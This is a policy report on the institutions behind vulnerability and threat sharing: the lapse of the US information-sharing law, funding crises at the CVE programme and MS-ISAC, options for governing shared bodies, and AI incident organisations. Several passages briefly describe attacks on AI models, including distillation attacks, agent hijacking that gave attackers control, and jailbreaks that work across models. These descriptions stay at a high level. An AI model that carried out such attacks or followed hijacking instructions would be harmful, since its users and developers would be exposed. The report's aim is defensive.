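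A week before the deadline, the outcome was still uncertain. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that on 3 December John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, began the procedure for a government funding package that might also include the defence bill. The negotiators had not yet released a text, so companies could not know whether their protection would last ten more years, a few more months or eight more days.

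People disagree about how much damage another lapse would do. At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, has not seen much change in sharing under the short extensions. But he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Established groups have contracts, habits and people who know each other, while Gold Eagle has to persuade companies to send it reports for the first time. The official may therefore be right about Gold Eagle even if most ISACs would carry on much as before.

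If the Act lapsed, Gold Eagle could offer some protection through its terms of participation, as the Wiley alert suggests. Those terms could require participants to keep a report confidential, but they couldn't stop an outsider, such as a customer or a state regulator, from suing the company.

Companies also have less protection when they meet officials to discuss threats. From 2006 they met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, and CISA has set up a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. Andersen said in February that the old council had no explicit focus on cybersecurity, and that the new framework would allow working groups on topics such as undersea cables. Critics complained that ANCHOR-CI lacks its predecessor's liability shield. Without that protection, lawyers may advise companies to say as little as possible in the meetings, which would limit the benefit of a broader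 agenda.

Even a ten-year renewal might leave it unclear whether the Act covers some AI threats. Daniel thinks one could argue that its existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add other threats, such as distillation attacks. In a distillation attack, someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The attacker may simply pay for accounts and ask a very large number of questions. A developer that wants to warn competitors about those accounts needs to know that the law treats them as a cyber threat, because otherwise it is sharing customer information with rivals.

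## Who pays, and what happens when a payer leaves

The bodies that collect flaw reports and warnings can lose their funding as well as their legal protection. In April 2025, the CVE programme came within a day of losing its contract. Five months later, the ISAC for American state and local governments lost all its federal support.

### Seven ways to pay

| Funding model | Example | Who gets the product | What the payer can demand | How the money ends |
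|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | CVE | Everyone | The work that the contract specifies | The contract expires, or the agency cancels it |
| Government grant | The state and local ISAC until 2025 | Everyone the programme is meant to serve | Work that fits the grant's purpose | The agency or Congress changes its priorities |
| Member dues | The same ISAC now | Mainly members | Useful services, often a vote | Members don't renew |
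| Product sales | CIS's ready-secured system images | Buyers, though profits can pay for free guidance | A product that works | Customers buy something else |
| Corporate sponsorship | FAIR Institute | Often everyone | Publicity, access, sometimes exclusivity | The sponsor changes strategy or owner |
| Subscriptions | BitSight | Subscribers | Information that others lack | Subscribers cancel |
| Philanthropy | METR | Usually everyone | Progress on the donor's cause | The grant runs out, or the donor moves on |

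Contracts and grants both let a government agency pay for something that anyone can use. Under a contract, the agency specifies the work it buys, while a grant supports the recipient's own programme and usually gives the agency less say over the details. Either can end even when users are satisfied, because the users aren't the ones paying.

Income from dues, sales and subscriptions usually falls more slowly, because customers leave one at a time, and the institution can learn something from their departures about what its work is worth. But it has to give less to people who don't pay. CIS partly avoids this by combining sales with free guidance, though a bad year for sales could then hurt the guidance too.

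Sponsors and donors can keep a product free without government money, but they may leave for reasons unrelated to its quality. For example, a new chief executive may want to spend the marketing budget elsewhere.

### The night the CVE contract nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the CVE Board that MITRE's contract to run the programme would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but nobody would add new records. That evening CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026. CISA confirmed the extension only the following morning, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* (2025).

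The explanations for the delay don't quite match. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity wrote that there had been "no funding issue", only a contract administration issue. Barsoum said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", which suggests that money was at least part of the problem. A CISA official later blamed a broad internal review of contracts, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). People close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been in doubt until the last minute.

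If Hartman is right, the problem was that CISA decided late, and a bigger budget would not have helped. A clause requiring CISA to decide six months before the contract expired might have prevented the scare at almost no cost.

Press reports also disagreed about the size of the contract. The Record reported $57.8 million, KrebsOnSecurity about $40 million and SecurityWeek $29 million. According to HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal records, the highest figure is the ceiling for one order that began on 17 April 2024 and could run until 16 March 2026. That is about $30 million a year at most. SecurityWeek's figure is almost exactly half the ceiling and may refer to a single year.

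Besides the CVE list, the order pays for CWE, which classifies flaws by type, and for engineering and purchasing advice for what the record calls "capability delivery". By the time of the extension, CISA had committed $24.2 million of the $57.8 million. It had committed $18.2 million under the previous year's order, which HigherGov describes in the same words.

A separate one-year order for CVE support, worth up to $8.2 million, began in September 2025. HigherGov lists NIST as the office that placed it. The records don't show how MITRE divides the work between the two orders, so outsiders still can't tell what the CVE list costs by itself.

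### A renewal that the Board has not seen

The second deadline, in March 2026, passed without a crisis. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that board members learned at their meeting on 21 January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a Board member, said he understood that CISA used to pay for CVE out of whatever was left in its budget and now gives it a higher priority. Allor had little reason to flatter CISA, because he also co-founded the CVE Foundation, which board members set up in 2025 to take over the programme.

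The terms are secret, though. One Board member has asked for the contract at several meetings, and MITRE has refused each time, citing legal protections. By March, CISA had not answered a freedom of information request for the contract. A person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* also reports that the Board cannot see the contract.

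Because of the secrecy, users don't know when the contract ends, how much notice CISA must give or whether it can reduce the work along the way. A company needs this information to decide whether to pay for a backup. During the 2025 scare, the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE identifiers so that it could keep numbering flaws if the programme stopped.

A protected line in CISA's budget also does little good if the whole budget shrinks. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would cut CISA by $386 million and 867 jobs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The part of the agency that handles vulnerability management, among other things, would lose $15.2 million. Congress can refuse these cuts, but MITRE has little protection because it also depends on the federal government for much of its other work. In April 2025, MITRE planned to lay off 442 people in Virginia after the government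 said it was cancelling more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts, Virginia Business reported.

Two House Democrats, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to write the CVE programme into law through an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the House Rules Committee did not select it for a vote. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees CVE at CISA, told a conference in August that legal recognition would help but that overly detailed rules could make the programme less flexible. In September CISA promised to sustain CVE "into the foreseeable future", according to Starks. Later CISA leaders could drop that pledge.

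### Eighteen thousand members, then fees

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which CIS runs, warns state and local governments about attacks and helps them respond. Its members include cities, school districts, hospitals and police departments. For two decades federal money let them join for free.

The MS-ISAC lost its federal funding in two stages, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. On 6 March 2025 the government cancelled funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis and incident response. CIS paid for this work itself while the rest of the federal agreement ran until 30 September. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that CIS spent roughly $1 million a month on the MS-ISAC in 2025.

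CIS introduced membership fees on 23 June 2025, a week before many states' budget year began. Some had already passed budgets with no money for dues. On the day federal funding ended, the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%:

- 21 states and two territories
- about 2,700 local bodies that joined individually
- 2,895 that belong because one of 15 states pays for all its localities

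Over half of the remaining members therefore depend on a state government's decision about whether to pay. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their access as a result. Connecticut found the money but isn't sure it can continue. Kentucky left because it decided that membership was not worth the price. Nobody had to make that judgement while membership was free, so some of the 18,574 probably valued the service very little.

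### Good data for fewer towns

John Gilligan, the head of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), says the MS-ISAC gets "as good quality threat information as we have in the past". CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* gives several reasons. Since 2021, CIS has added nearly 300,000 sensors on individual computers, which provide richer data than its network sensors. It has also removed or restricted poor sources. Some federal feeds had supplied over 35% of its data, but on average less than 2% of that was unique and shareable. CIS concedes that staff cuts hurt its analysis at first, but says automation and federal agencies asking it for help less often have since made up for this.

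The claim is plausible, because losing a small town with no sensors removes little data. Cybersecurity Dive reports only slight dips in all three main sources of data. But CIS is judging a product it now has to sell, and sensor counts don't show which attacks the remaining sensors miss. If criminals move to towns that have left, the data from paying members could become less representative even if its quality stays high.

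Even if Gilligan is entirely right, far fewer organisations now get the data. The MS-ISAC has 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, and 254 of these get a free or discounted membership. Former members can still read public versions of its reports, but they typically get analysis about two weeks after members do, and security advisories up to 72 hours after. Attackers could exploit the React flaw within a day, so a town that waited three days for the advisory would have been exposed while paying members were already updating. Towns that leave may also find cyber insurance harder to afford, because insurers consider ISAC membership.

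In February, CIS was trying to soften the loss by offering small governments a free first year and planning a free tier, MS-ISAC Connect, for everyone else. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) counted around 3,000 organisations that had joined individually by then, compared with about 2,700 in June. The two counts may use different definitions, but they show no sign of a quick recovery. CIS was still removing thousands of governments that had neither cancelled nor paid. The first budget year in which states could plan for the fee started on 1 July 2026, after the June count.

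Attempts to restore federal funding have made little progress. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would give the MS-ISAC $50 million a year from fiscal 2027, or about $2,600 for each of the 19,000 organisations he says it used to serve. He gave no date for introducing it, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. Congress has been more willing to help the sister centre for election offices, which also lost its funding in 2025. A Homeland Security funding bill provided $39.6 million for election security, including that centre, according to CyberScoop.

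States also want money from a wider grant programme for local cybersecurity. MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants* reported in May that Congress had reauthorised the programme without funding it. State and local associations then asked the Senate for $300 million a year, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* that the programme was still the top request of the states' technology chiefs in September. The grants would help the MS-ISAC only if the programme's rules let states spend them on dues. Congress could also pass a CVE law without funding it.

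CISA rescued CVE overnight, while the MS-ISAC had more than six months' warning and still lost its funding. Part of the reason is probably that a halt in new CVE numbers would have caused problems for software makers, banks and foreign governments in the same week, and many of them have influence in Washington. The MS-ISAC served thousands of local governments, each of which could manage without the service until the next attack. A new AI body that mainly helps small organisations should expect to be in the MS-ISAC's position.

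### What the AI bodies live on

| Body | Main source of money | Known amounts | Likeliest way to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, plus companies that pay for joint projects | No separate public budget known | Companies stop joining projects, or MITRE cuts back |
| METR | Donations | About $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors, announced in 2024 | A few large grants end |
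| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | £100 million to start in 2023; later about £66 million a year | A new government or a tight spending review |
| MLCommons | Dues and support from member companies | No public breakdown known | Large AI and chip companies leave |
| Frontier Model Forum | Fees from member developers | No public breakdown known | One or two developers leave |
| AI Incident Database | Grants and donations, with much volunteer work | Small | A single grant ends, or key volunteers stop |

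The UK institute has by far the largest known budget, and like CVE it depends on one government. That government can plan several years of spending at a time, which gives the institute more warning than MITRE had in April 2025. But ministers can change the institute's purpose. In 2025 they changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and narrowed its focus.

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so no developer can punish it by withholding a fee. But it relies on them for access to unreleased models, and some have given it free computing credits. A developer could therefore seriously damage METR's work by withdrawing access or credits, a kind of dependence that budgets don't show.

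MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum each have several payers, but Microsoft and Google belong to both. Microsoft also contributes to ATLAS. If a slump in AI spending made the two companies cut their memberships, several of the bodies in the table would lose funding in the same year.

MITRE's government work on AI can be short-term. NIST renewed MITRE's contract to run its cybersecurity FFRDC for five years, to 2029 (MITRE, 2024). But a NIST order for an AI security centre, worth up to $9.9 million, was due to end on 29 October 2026, after one year (HigherGov). Although the order is not for ATLAS, it illustrates how an institution can have a long contract while its projects are funded a year at a time.

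### Five months of money

Suppose an AI incident body takes in and spends $20 million a year and has $5 million in reserve. If a payer that provides 60% of its income leaves without notice, the body loses $12 million a year, or $1 million a month. The reserve would cover that loss for five months if the body kept every service open.

| What the body does | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|
| Keeps full service | 5 months |
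| Cuts spending to $14 million at once | 10 months |
| Waits three months, then makes the same cut | 7 months |
| Keeps full service, but the payer that left gave only 10% | 30 months |

Waiting three months for the payer to return would use up $3 million, more than half the reserve. But if the body cuts spending at once, it may dismiss the analysts whose work would persuade somebody new to pay. To survive indefinitely without new income, it would have to cut its spending to $8 million.

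Five months is a short time to replace $12 million. Foundations may take that long to consider an application, and a government that has just passed its budget may have nothing to offer until the next year. CIS faced a funding gap of about the same size for the MS-ISAC and lasted longer because it had income from other products. The AI Incident Database and METR have no such income.

### What it costs to be safer

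An endowment is a fund that a body invests to cover its costs. At a spending rate of 4% a year, replacing the $12 million would take an endowment of $300 million. Donors could instead spend the $300 million directly and cover the same bill for 25 years, even with no investment returns. Permanence is expensive in a field where nobody knows which products will be useful in ten years. An endowed body can also keep running long after its users have stopped needing it.

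Multi-year grants are cheaper. With a five-year promise, the body can hire people who wouldn't accept a one-year job, and it knows when the money will end. In return, the payer can't move the money to something better during those years. The body faces the same danger when the grants end unless it staggers them so that, say, a third of its income comes up for renewal each year. A promise to give 12 months' notice commits the payer to even less. In the example, it would extend full service from five months to 17.

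A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry. American listed companies and brokers pay one to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. A levy of 0.02% on AI companies with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise the full $20 million, and the product could stay free for everyone. No company could save money by letting its competitors pay. But a levy needs a law, and legislators would have to decide which companies count as AI companies. Whoever approves the budget each year also gains power over the body, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission has over the accounting board.

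The body can spread its dues across many members without a law. If 200 members each pay $100,000, losing one costs it 0.5% of its income. But it has to spend time recruiting and keeping members, and many hospitals and small companies could not afford the fee. There also aren't 200 frontier developers to recruit, so most of the money would have to come from organisations that use AI, such as banks and insurers. A large membership offers less protection if many members could leave for the same reason. If 120 of the 200 were AI start-ups and all left in the same year because of a slump, the body would again have lost $12 million, and its reserve would last five months.

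## Who should run a shared body

Six kinds of operator could run a shared body, deciding what it publishes and whom it admits. None is clearly best for every task.

| Operator | Best argument for it | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | It has a public mandate and can get legal powers | A new administration can change its priorities, and other countries may not accept it |
| Contractor such as MITRE | It has skilled staff and no product to protect | It answers to the agency that pays |
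| Independent foundation | No single government or company has to control it | It cannot compel anyone, and large donors may gain control |
| Industry consortium | Its members know the subject and can put decisions into practice | They may write rules that suit themselves |
| Single company | It can decide quickly and spend its own money | It can change the terms or sell the product |
| Frontier developers together | They have the best data and the largest stake | They would be judging their own failures |

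The CVE programme has argued about the first three since its funding scare in April 2025.

### CISA against the CVE Foundation

The day after MITRE's warning, members of the CVE Board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* reports that they had spent a year preparing. They thought that a resource the whole world uses should not depend on one government, and that government oversight threatened the programme's neutrality as well as its survival.

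CISA replied in September 2025 with *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, in which its cybersecurity chief, Nick Andersen, claimed the leading role for the agency. He warned that private operators have conflicts of interest and put "shareholder value over national security". He also warned of industry capture, in which a body serves those it depends on or judges instead of its users.

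The Foundation is a charity with no shareholders, so the argument about shareholders does not apply to it. A better argument, from a CISA planning document quoted in The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, is that a software maker has to choose between warning users about a flaw and protecting its reputation. If software makers paid most of the Foundation's bills, they would have influence over a public list of flaws in their own products.

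But software makers already have some of that influence, because many are CNAs and get the first say on flaws in their own products. The programme's rules limit this conflict of interest by letting researchers turn to MITRE instead. Either a foundation or CISA could keep or weaken those rules, so the choice of owner doesn't determine how well the programme handles such conflicts.

Andersen also called CISA a "neutral steward". This is mostly fair among software makers, since CISA sells no software, but harder to accept among countries. The US government sometimes keeps a flaw secret so that its spies can use it, and it has a published procedure for deciding when. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. The danger that a government will exploit flaws reported to a body it runs is small for the CVE list, which contains flaws that are already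 public. It is much larger for a clearing-house that holds unfixed flaws, and a foreign bank could reasonably hesitate to send its findings to one that the US Treasury houses.

Board members told The Record that CISA had never been the programme's steward or its leading contributor. By their count, the US government was one of 470 contributors. Tax money paid for about 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 records published in six months, or 9.6%, and CISA itself wrote 146. But these figures cover only the writing of records. CISA was paying for the common rules, the website and MITRE's dozen or so analysts, without which the other 90% would not form a single list.

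CISA and the Foundation disagreed less than their language suggested. CISA's plan mentioned "diversified funding" and global participation in governance, and the Foundation called the two sides' goals compatible. A commentator on Energy Central claimed that the Foundation had raised a lot of money and would buy out MITRE's contract in March 2026, then run the programme with MITRE. Instead, CISA kept the contract going.

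MITRE's position shows the limits of using a contractor. US procurement rules require a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) to work in the public interest and stay free of conflicts of interest. In return, it can get unusual access to sensitive government and company data. This makes a body like MITRE well suited to holding confidential data, but it doesn't give users a way to direct the work. The CVE Board approves policy but cannot make MITRE carry it out quickly. CISA's strategy (2025) calls transparency "central to trust", but the Board has not been able to see MITRE's contract.

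### A board that CISA would mostly appoint

In June 2026 two House Democrats proposed writing the programme into the annual defence bill. Tod Beardsley, a Board member and former CISA official, compared the existing Board with the proposed one in a post for his employer, the security company runZero (2026).

| | Board in mid-2026 | Board under Amendment 812 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 21 full members and three liaisons | 15 members |
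| Legal position | Volunteers who govern themselves | A board set up by federal law |
| CISA's role | Three of the 24 seats and no power to appoint | A permanent seat, and its director appoints all rotating members |
| Other permanent seats | None | NIST and the top-level CVE authorities |
| Foreign governments | No seats | Can hold rotating seats |

CISA's director would choose at least eight of the 15 members, a majority, because at most seven seats would be permanent. The amendment contained some protection against abuse. The director would have to consider recommendations from Congress, industry, universities and others. At least five of the first rotating members would come from the old Board, and the director could remove a member only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. Terms of three and five years would stop one director from replacing everyone at once.

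The amendment would also have let CISA keep any funds Congress provided until it spent them, whereas most agencies lose what is left at the end of the year. It would have let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad, and required CISA and NIST to write a ten-year modernisation plan. Beardsley thinks ten years is far too long for urgent problems such as the flood of AI-generated reports.

He likes much of the proposal, even though he might lose his Board seat because of it. As a Board member, he is "desperate" for real authority to make the operator update its website and raise the standard for records. He worries most that other countries will build their own systems if CVE openly becomes a US government function. But he points out that they cooperate happily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

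CISA wanted only part of what the proposal offered it. At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik warned against overly detailed rules and used the CVE pilot for AI companies as her example, Government Executive reports. The programme may need to bring AI experts into its leadership, and a law that fixed who may sit on the Board could prevent that. Her point is reasonable, but an agency also has an obvious interest in a law that secures its role and leaves it free to decide the rest.

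The amendment did not get a vote. According to runZero, the House Rules Committee included it on 29 June in the terms for debating the bill, but the House rejected those terms the next day. Government Executive reports that the committee did not select the amendment for the floor, presumably when it set the second terms in July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill on 22 July. The Senate's version did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote.

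Negotiators could still add the text to the final bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecasts that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so the two sponsors may find it easier to try again then. For now, CISA runs the programme through a contract, as it did before the scare.

### Europe's database and GCVE

Users who distrust an operator can complain or leave. The European Union has prepared to leave the CVE system but still uses it. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as EU law required. The database gives flaws its own numbers but lists the CVE numbers beside them. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who runs ENISA's vulnerability services, said at the Black Hat conference that the database relies on CVE identifiers and does not compete with them.

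ENISA has meanwhile gained influence inside the programme. It became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and it now wants to be a top-level Root like CISA and MITRE. Carvalho described a federated model in which organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would each oversee the CNAs in their region. Europe already has about a fifth of all CNAs. Amendment 812 would have made CVE more American, but it might also have given Europe a lasting vote, because a top-level Root could have held a permanent seat on the Board.

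The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) goes further by letting each participating organisation issue identifiers under its own number, without requesting a block from a central body or following central rules on what counts as a flaw. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, launched it in April 2025. GCVE reserves the number 0 for existing CVE entries, so CVE-2025-55182, the React flaw, becomes GCVE-0-2025-55182. A scanner can therefore handle both systems without a translation table for old flaws.

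This freedom could help with AI. A group of AI security researchers could join GCVE and give one number to a jailbreak that works on three companies' models, without waiting for the CVE programme to decide whether it is a vulnerability. But another group could number the same jailbreak differently, or split it into three, and nobody would have the authority to choose between them. GCVE avoids a single point of failure by having no central authority, but users of a common list often need one to settle such disagreements.

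An example with invented numbers shows when a second system is worth having. Suppose the central list has a 5% chance each year of stopping for a month, which would cost users $400 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. A standby copy that prevents three-quarters of the damage would save an expected $15 million a year, so it would be well worth a yearly cost of $3 million. A rival list might prevent all the damage, but if matching the two lists cost users $50 million a year, it would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a stoppage were above 12.5%.

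Europe's database is close to the standby, because it follows CVE's numbering and could continue alone for a while. It also gives users an alternative, a benefit that the example leaves out. An operator has more reason to listen to users who can leave, and CISA talked more about a "global program" after Europe had its own database.

People inside the programme disagree about how likely a real split is. In Cybersecurity Dive's account of the August conferences, Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft saw no present risk of two systems emerging, but her colleague Lisa Olson thought CVE had to "rise to the moment" to keep a competitor from taking its place. CISA now proposes to measure trust in the programme partly by surveying its partners (SC Media, *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, 2026), but those surveys will miss anyone who has already left.

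### What a change of government did to the AI Safety Institute

The case for a government operator depends on whether its mandate will last. NIST's experience with AI is a fair test because an administration changed NIST's mandate while much of the technical work was under way.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still run voluntary tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

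The institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and both companies kept working with CAISI on security. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in its ChatGPT agent. When combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That month CAISI also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions.

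The wider idea of safety survived less well. NIST had set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to support the institute. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new member agreement had dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the consortium's work and included a request for less "ideological bias". NIST kept the consortium but renamed it more than a year later, in May 2026, and invited new members.

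This is fairly reassuring for a security team, since a test for agent hijacking is just as useful under either name. It is less reassuring for a body that collects reports of all kinds of AI failure. An incident database that records discrimination by AI systems could lose that category after an election, and its figures from before and after would no longer be comparable. Foreign users also have reason to doubt an evaluator whose duties include defending one country's companies, even if its tests are accurate.

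Congress had never written the institute into law, so a cabinet secretary could redefine it with an announcement. This is the best argument for something like Amendment 812. A statute would have made it harder for Lutnick to narrow the mandate, but it would also have brought the rigidity that Cerkovnik fears.

### How ICANN left American oversight

The United States has given up control of a shared technical resource before. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, coordinates the internet's names and addresses. From 1998 it did part of this under a contract with the Commerce Department, and other governments objected for years. In March 2014 the department said it would give up its role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan, but it ruled out any plan that handed the role to another government or a group of governments.

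Engineers, companies, governments and user groups took two years to write a plan for the transfer. They gave the user and industry groups within ICANN the power to reject its budget and remove its directors, and they strengthened its independent review process. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a judge refused to block it. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and the internet kept working as before.

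ICANN still faced disputes over capture after it left federal oversight. It gets most of its money from companies that sell domain names. In 2019 it removed the price caps on .org addresses, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. A private equity firm then tried to buy the company that runs .org. ICANN refused its consent in 2020, after California's attorney general urged it to. The attorney general still oversaw ICANN because it was a Californian charity.

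The precedent shows that a careful transfer can work, but the CVE programme differs from ICANN in ways that make one harder:

- The Commerce Department wanted to leave, while CISA wants to stay.
- ICANN already employed the staff who did the work. The CVE Foundation would need MITRE, which has the people, the systems and the trademark.
- ICANN could live on fees from domain sales. CVE numbers are free, and charging for them would encourage people to leave flaws unnumbered.

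The CVE programme depends on people as much as on contracts. Katie Noble, a Board member from Intel, told a conference in spring 2026 that the "human glue" holding the programme together was a concern alongside its funding, according to IT Brew (2026). A new operator could quickly copy the list, but not the working relationships among hundreds of CNAs.

CVE's users can also leave more easily than ICANN's could. If two rival bodies ran the internet's main directory, the same web address could lead to different sites, so nobody had a practical alternative to ICANN. Having two lists of security flaws is only a nuisance, and software can partly fix it. CVE's users therefore need less elaborate protection against a bad operator, though they still need some.

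ICANN is an even weaker guide for an AI clearing-house. ICANN mainly produces public information, while a clearing-house must not reveal working attacks until someone fixes the flaws they exploit. Meetings open to everyone therefore suit ICANN's work much better than a clearing-house's.

### When companies are in charge

A single company can start fastest. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 without waiting for a standards body, and competitors adopted it within months. But competitors that build on a company's product have to trust the company not to change it for its own benefit. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. Starting inside a company and moving to a foundation once rivals depend on the product may be a good route for AI security tools too,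 but only if the company is willing to give up control.

Frontier developers have the strongest claim to run a body that deals with failures of their models, since they hold most of the evidence and have to make the repairs. But if they ran it, the same few companies would decide which failures count, how serious they are and when to publish them. The CVE pilot suggests a narrower role, because it bars AI companies from assigning CVE numbers to flaws in the products of other CVE Numbering Authorities. Under a similar limit for AI flaws, developers would supply the evidence and someone else would classify the flaws.

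An industry consortium spreads control across more companies, but its members can act together against companies outside it. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that the National Fire Protection Association might allow plastic pipes in its model electrical code. The steel makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association found that they had got around its rules without breaking them. In 1988, the US Supreme Court ruled that the largest steel pipe producer, Allied Tube, was not immune from antitrust liability for its part in the campaign.

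AI companies could do something similar with a control list. Developers of hosted models might require every provider to monitor its users' requests, which the maker of a downloadable model cannot do. Monitoring catches misuse, but the rule would also shut out competitors. A consortium can reduce this danger by giving votes to companies that use AI, limiting each industry's share of the votes and publishing the reasons for each requirement.

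Antitrust law allows rivals to cooperate extensively on security. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices. Developers that exchange the text of a jailbreak and the model versions it affects are probably safe. They would take a much greater risk if they also agreed on launch dates, the price of a safer version or which customers to refuse.

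The difficult cases lie between these. If the three agree not to release any model that fails a shared security test, they may prevent harm, but they would also be agreeing to limit what they sell. An independent body can reduce the antitrust risk by setting the test, collecting each company's results separately and letting each company decide alone what to do. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The antitrust protection in the 2015 information-sharing Act covers exchanges of threat information, so it may not cover an agreement about releases.

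### Which tasks suit which operator

The table sets out what each feature of a task implies for the choice, if the other features are equal.

| Feature of the task | Operator it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | A contractor or independent body | Companies will not willingly send their failures to a competitor or a regulator |
| Power to compel | A government agency | Only a law can oblige the unwilling |
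| Need for speed | A company, or the developers themselves | They can act without a vote, and on their own systems |
| Need for acceptance abroad | A foundation, or a federation of regional bodies | No single government controls it |
| Users can easily leave | Almost any operator | A bad one loses its users |
| Users cannot easily leave | An agency or foundation with outside checks | A company could raise prices or change the terms |

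A government's power to compel reporting matters most when companies profit from staying silent. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of connected products to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of them. No foundation could impose that duty. A government can also give orders to its own departments, and the House's defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. But compulsion tends to make companies less frank, because they will send what the law requires and may omit anything their lawyers say they can.

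Most real tasks have several of these features at once. A clearing-house for AI flaws needs secrecy, speed, acceptance abroad and occasionally the power to make a developer answer. No operator in the table offers all four, so it is probably better to divide the work. For the jailbreak on three hosted models, an independent body could receive the report and decide that it describes one flaw. Each developer would test and repair its own model, and a government agency would step in only if a developer ignored the report. The CVE programme already divides its work in a similar way.

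Dividing the work adds delays at each handover and lets everyone blame someone else when a report goes missing. The body in the middle therefore needs a deadline for each step, like the CVE programme's 72-hour limits.

Founders can also make it easier for users to leave later. They can publish the data under a licence that lets others copy it, put the trademark in a separate trust and require the operator to hand over its systems if it loses the contract. These terms are much easier to obtain at the start than from an operator that has already become indispensable.

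## How to check whether a body can be trusted

Founders can write good terms into a body's charter, but most users find the body years later, when its funders and staff may have changed. Outsiders can still learn a lot about who controls it from its tax returns, donor lists, contracts, licences and old versions of its reports.

### Seven questions

| Question | Where to look | What failure looks like |
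|---|---|---|
| Who funds it, and in what shares? | Accounts, lists of donors and contracts | Twenty names and no amounts |
| Who appoints and removes its leaders? | Bylaws, tax return | The largest funder fills most of the seats |
| Who may block publication? | The terms of each project | A company stops a bad result, and readers never learn that it existed |
| How does it declare conflicts? | Conflict policy, notes in each report | A general policy, but no report ever names a conflict |
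| How does it correct errors? | Dated versions, lists of changes | A number changes overnight without explanation |
| Can others repeat its work? | Published data, methods and code | Outsiders get a score and no way to check it |
| Can users copy the data and leave? | Licence, export files | Users may read the data but not republish them |

Each donor's share of the funding matters because a list of names doesn't show whether one donor dominates. A list of 20 donors looks the same whether each gives 5% or one gives 62% and the other 19 give 2% each.

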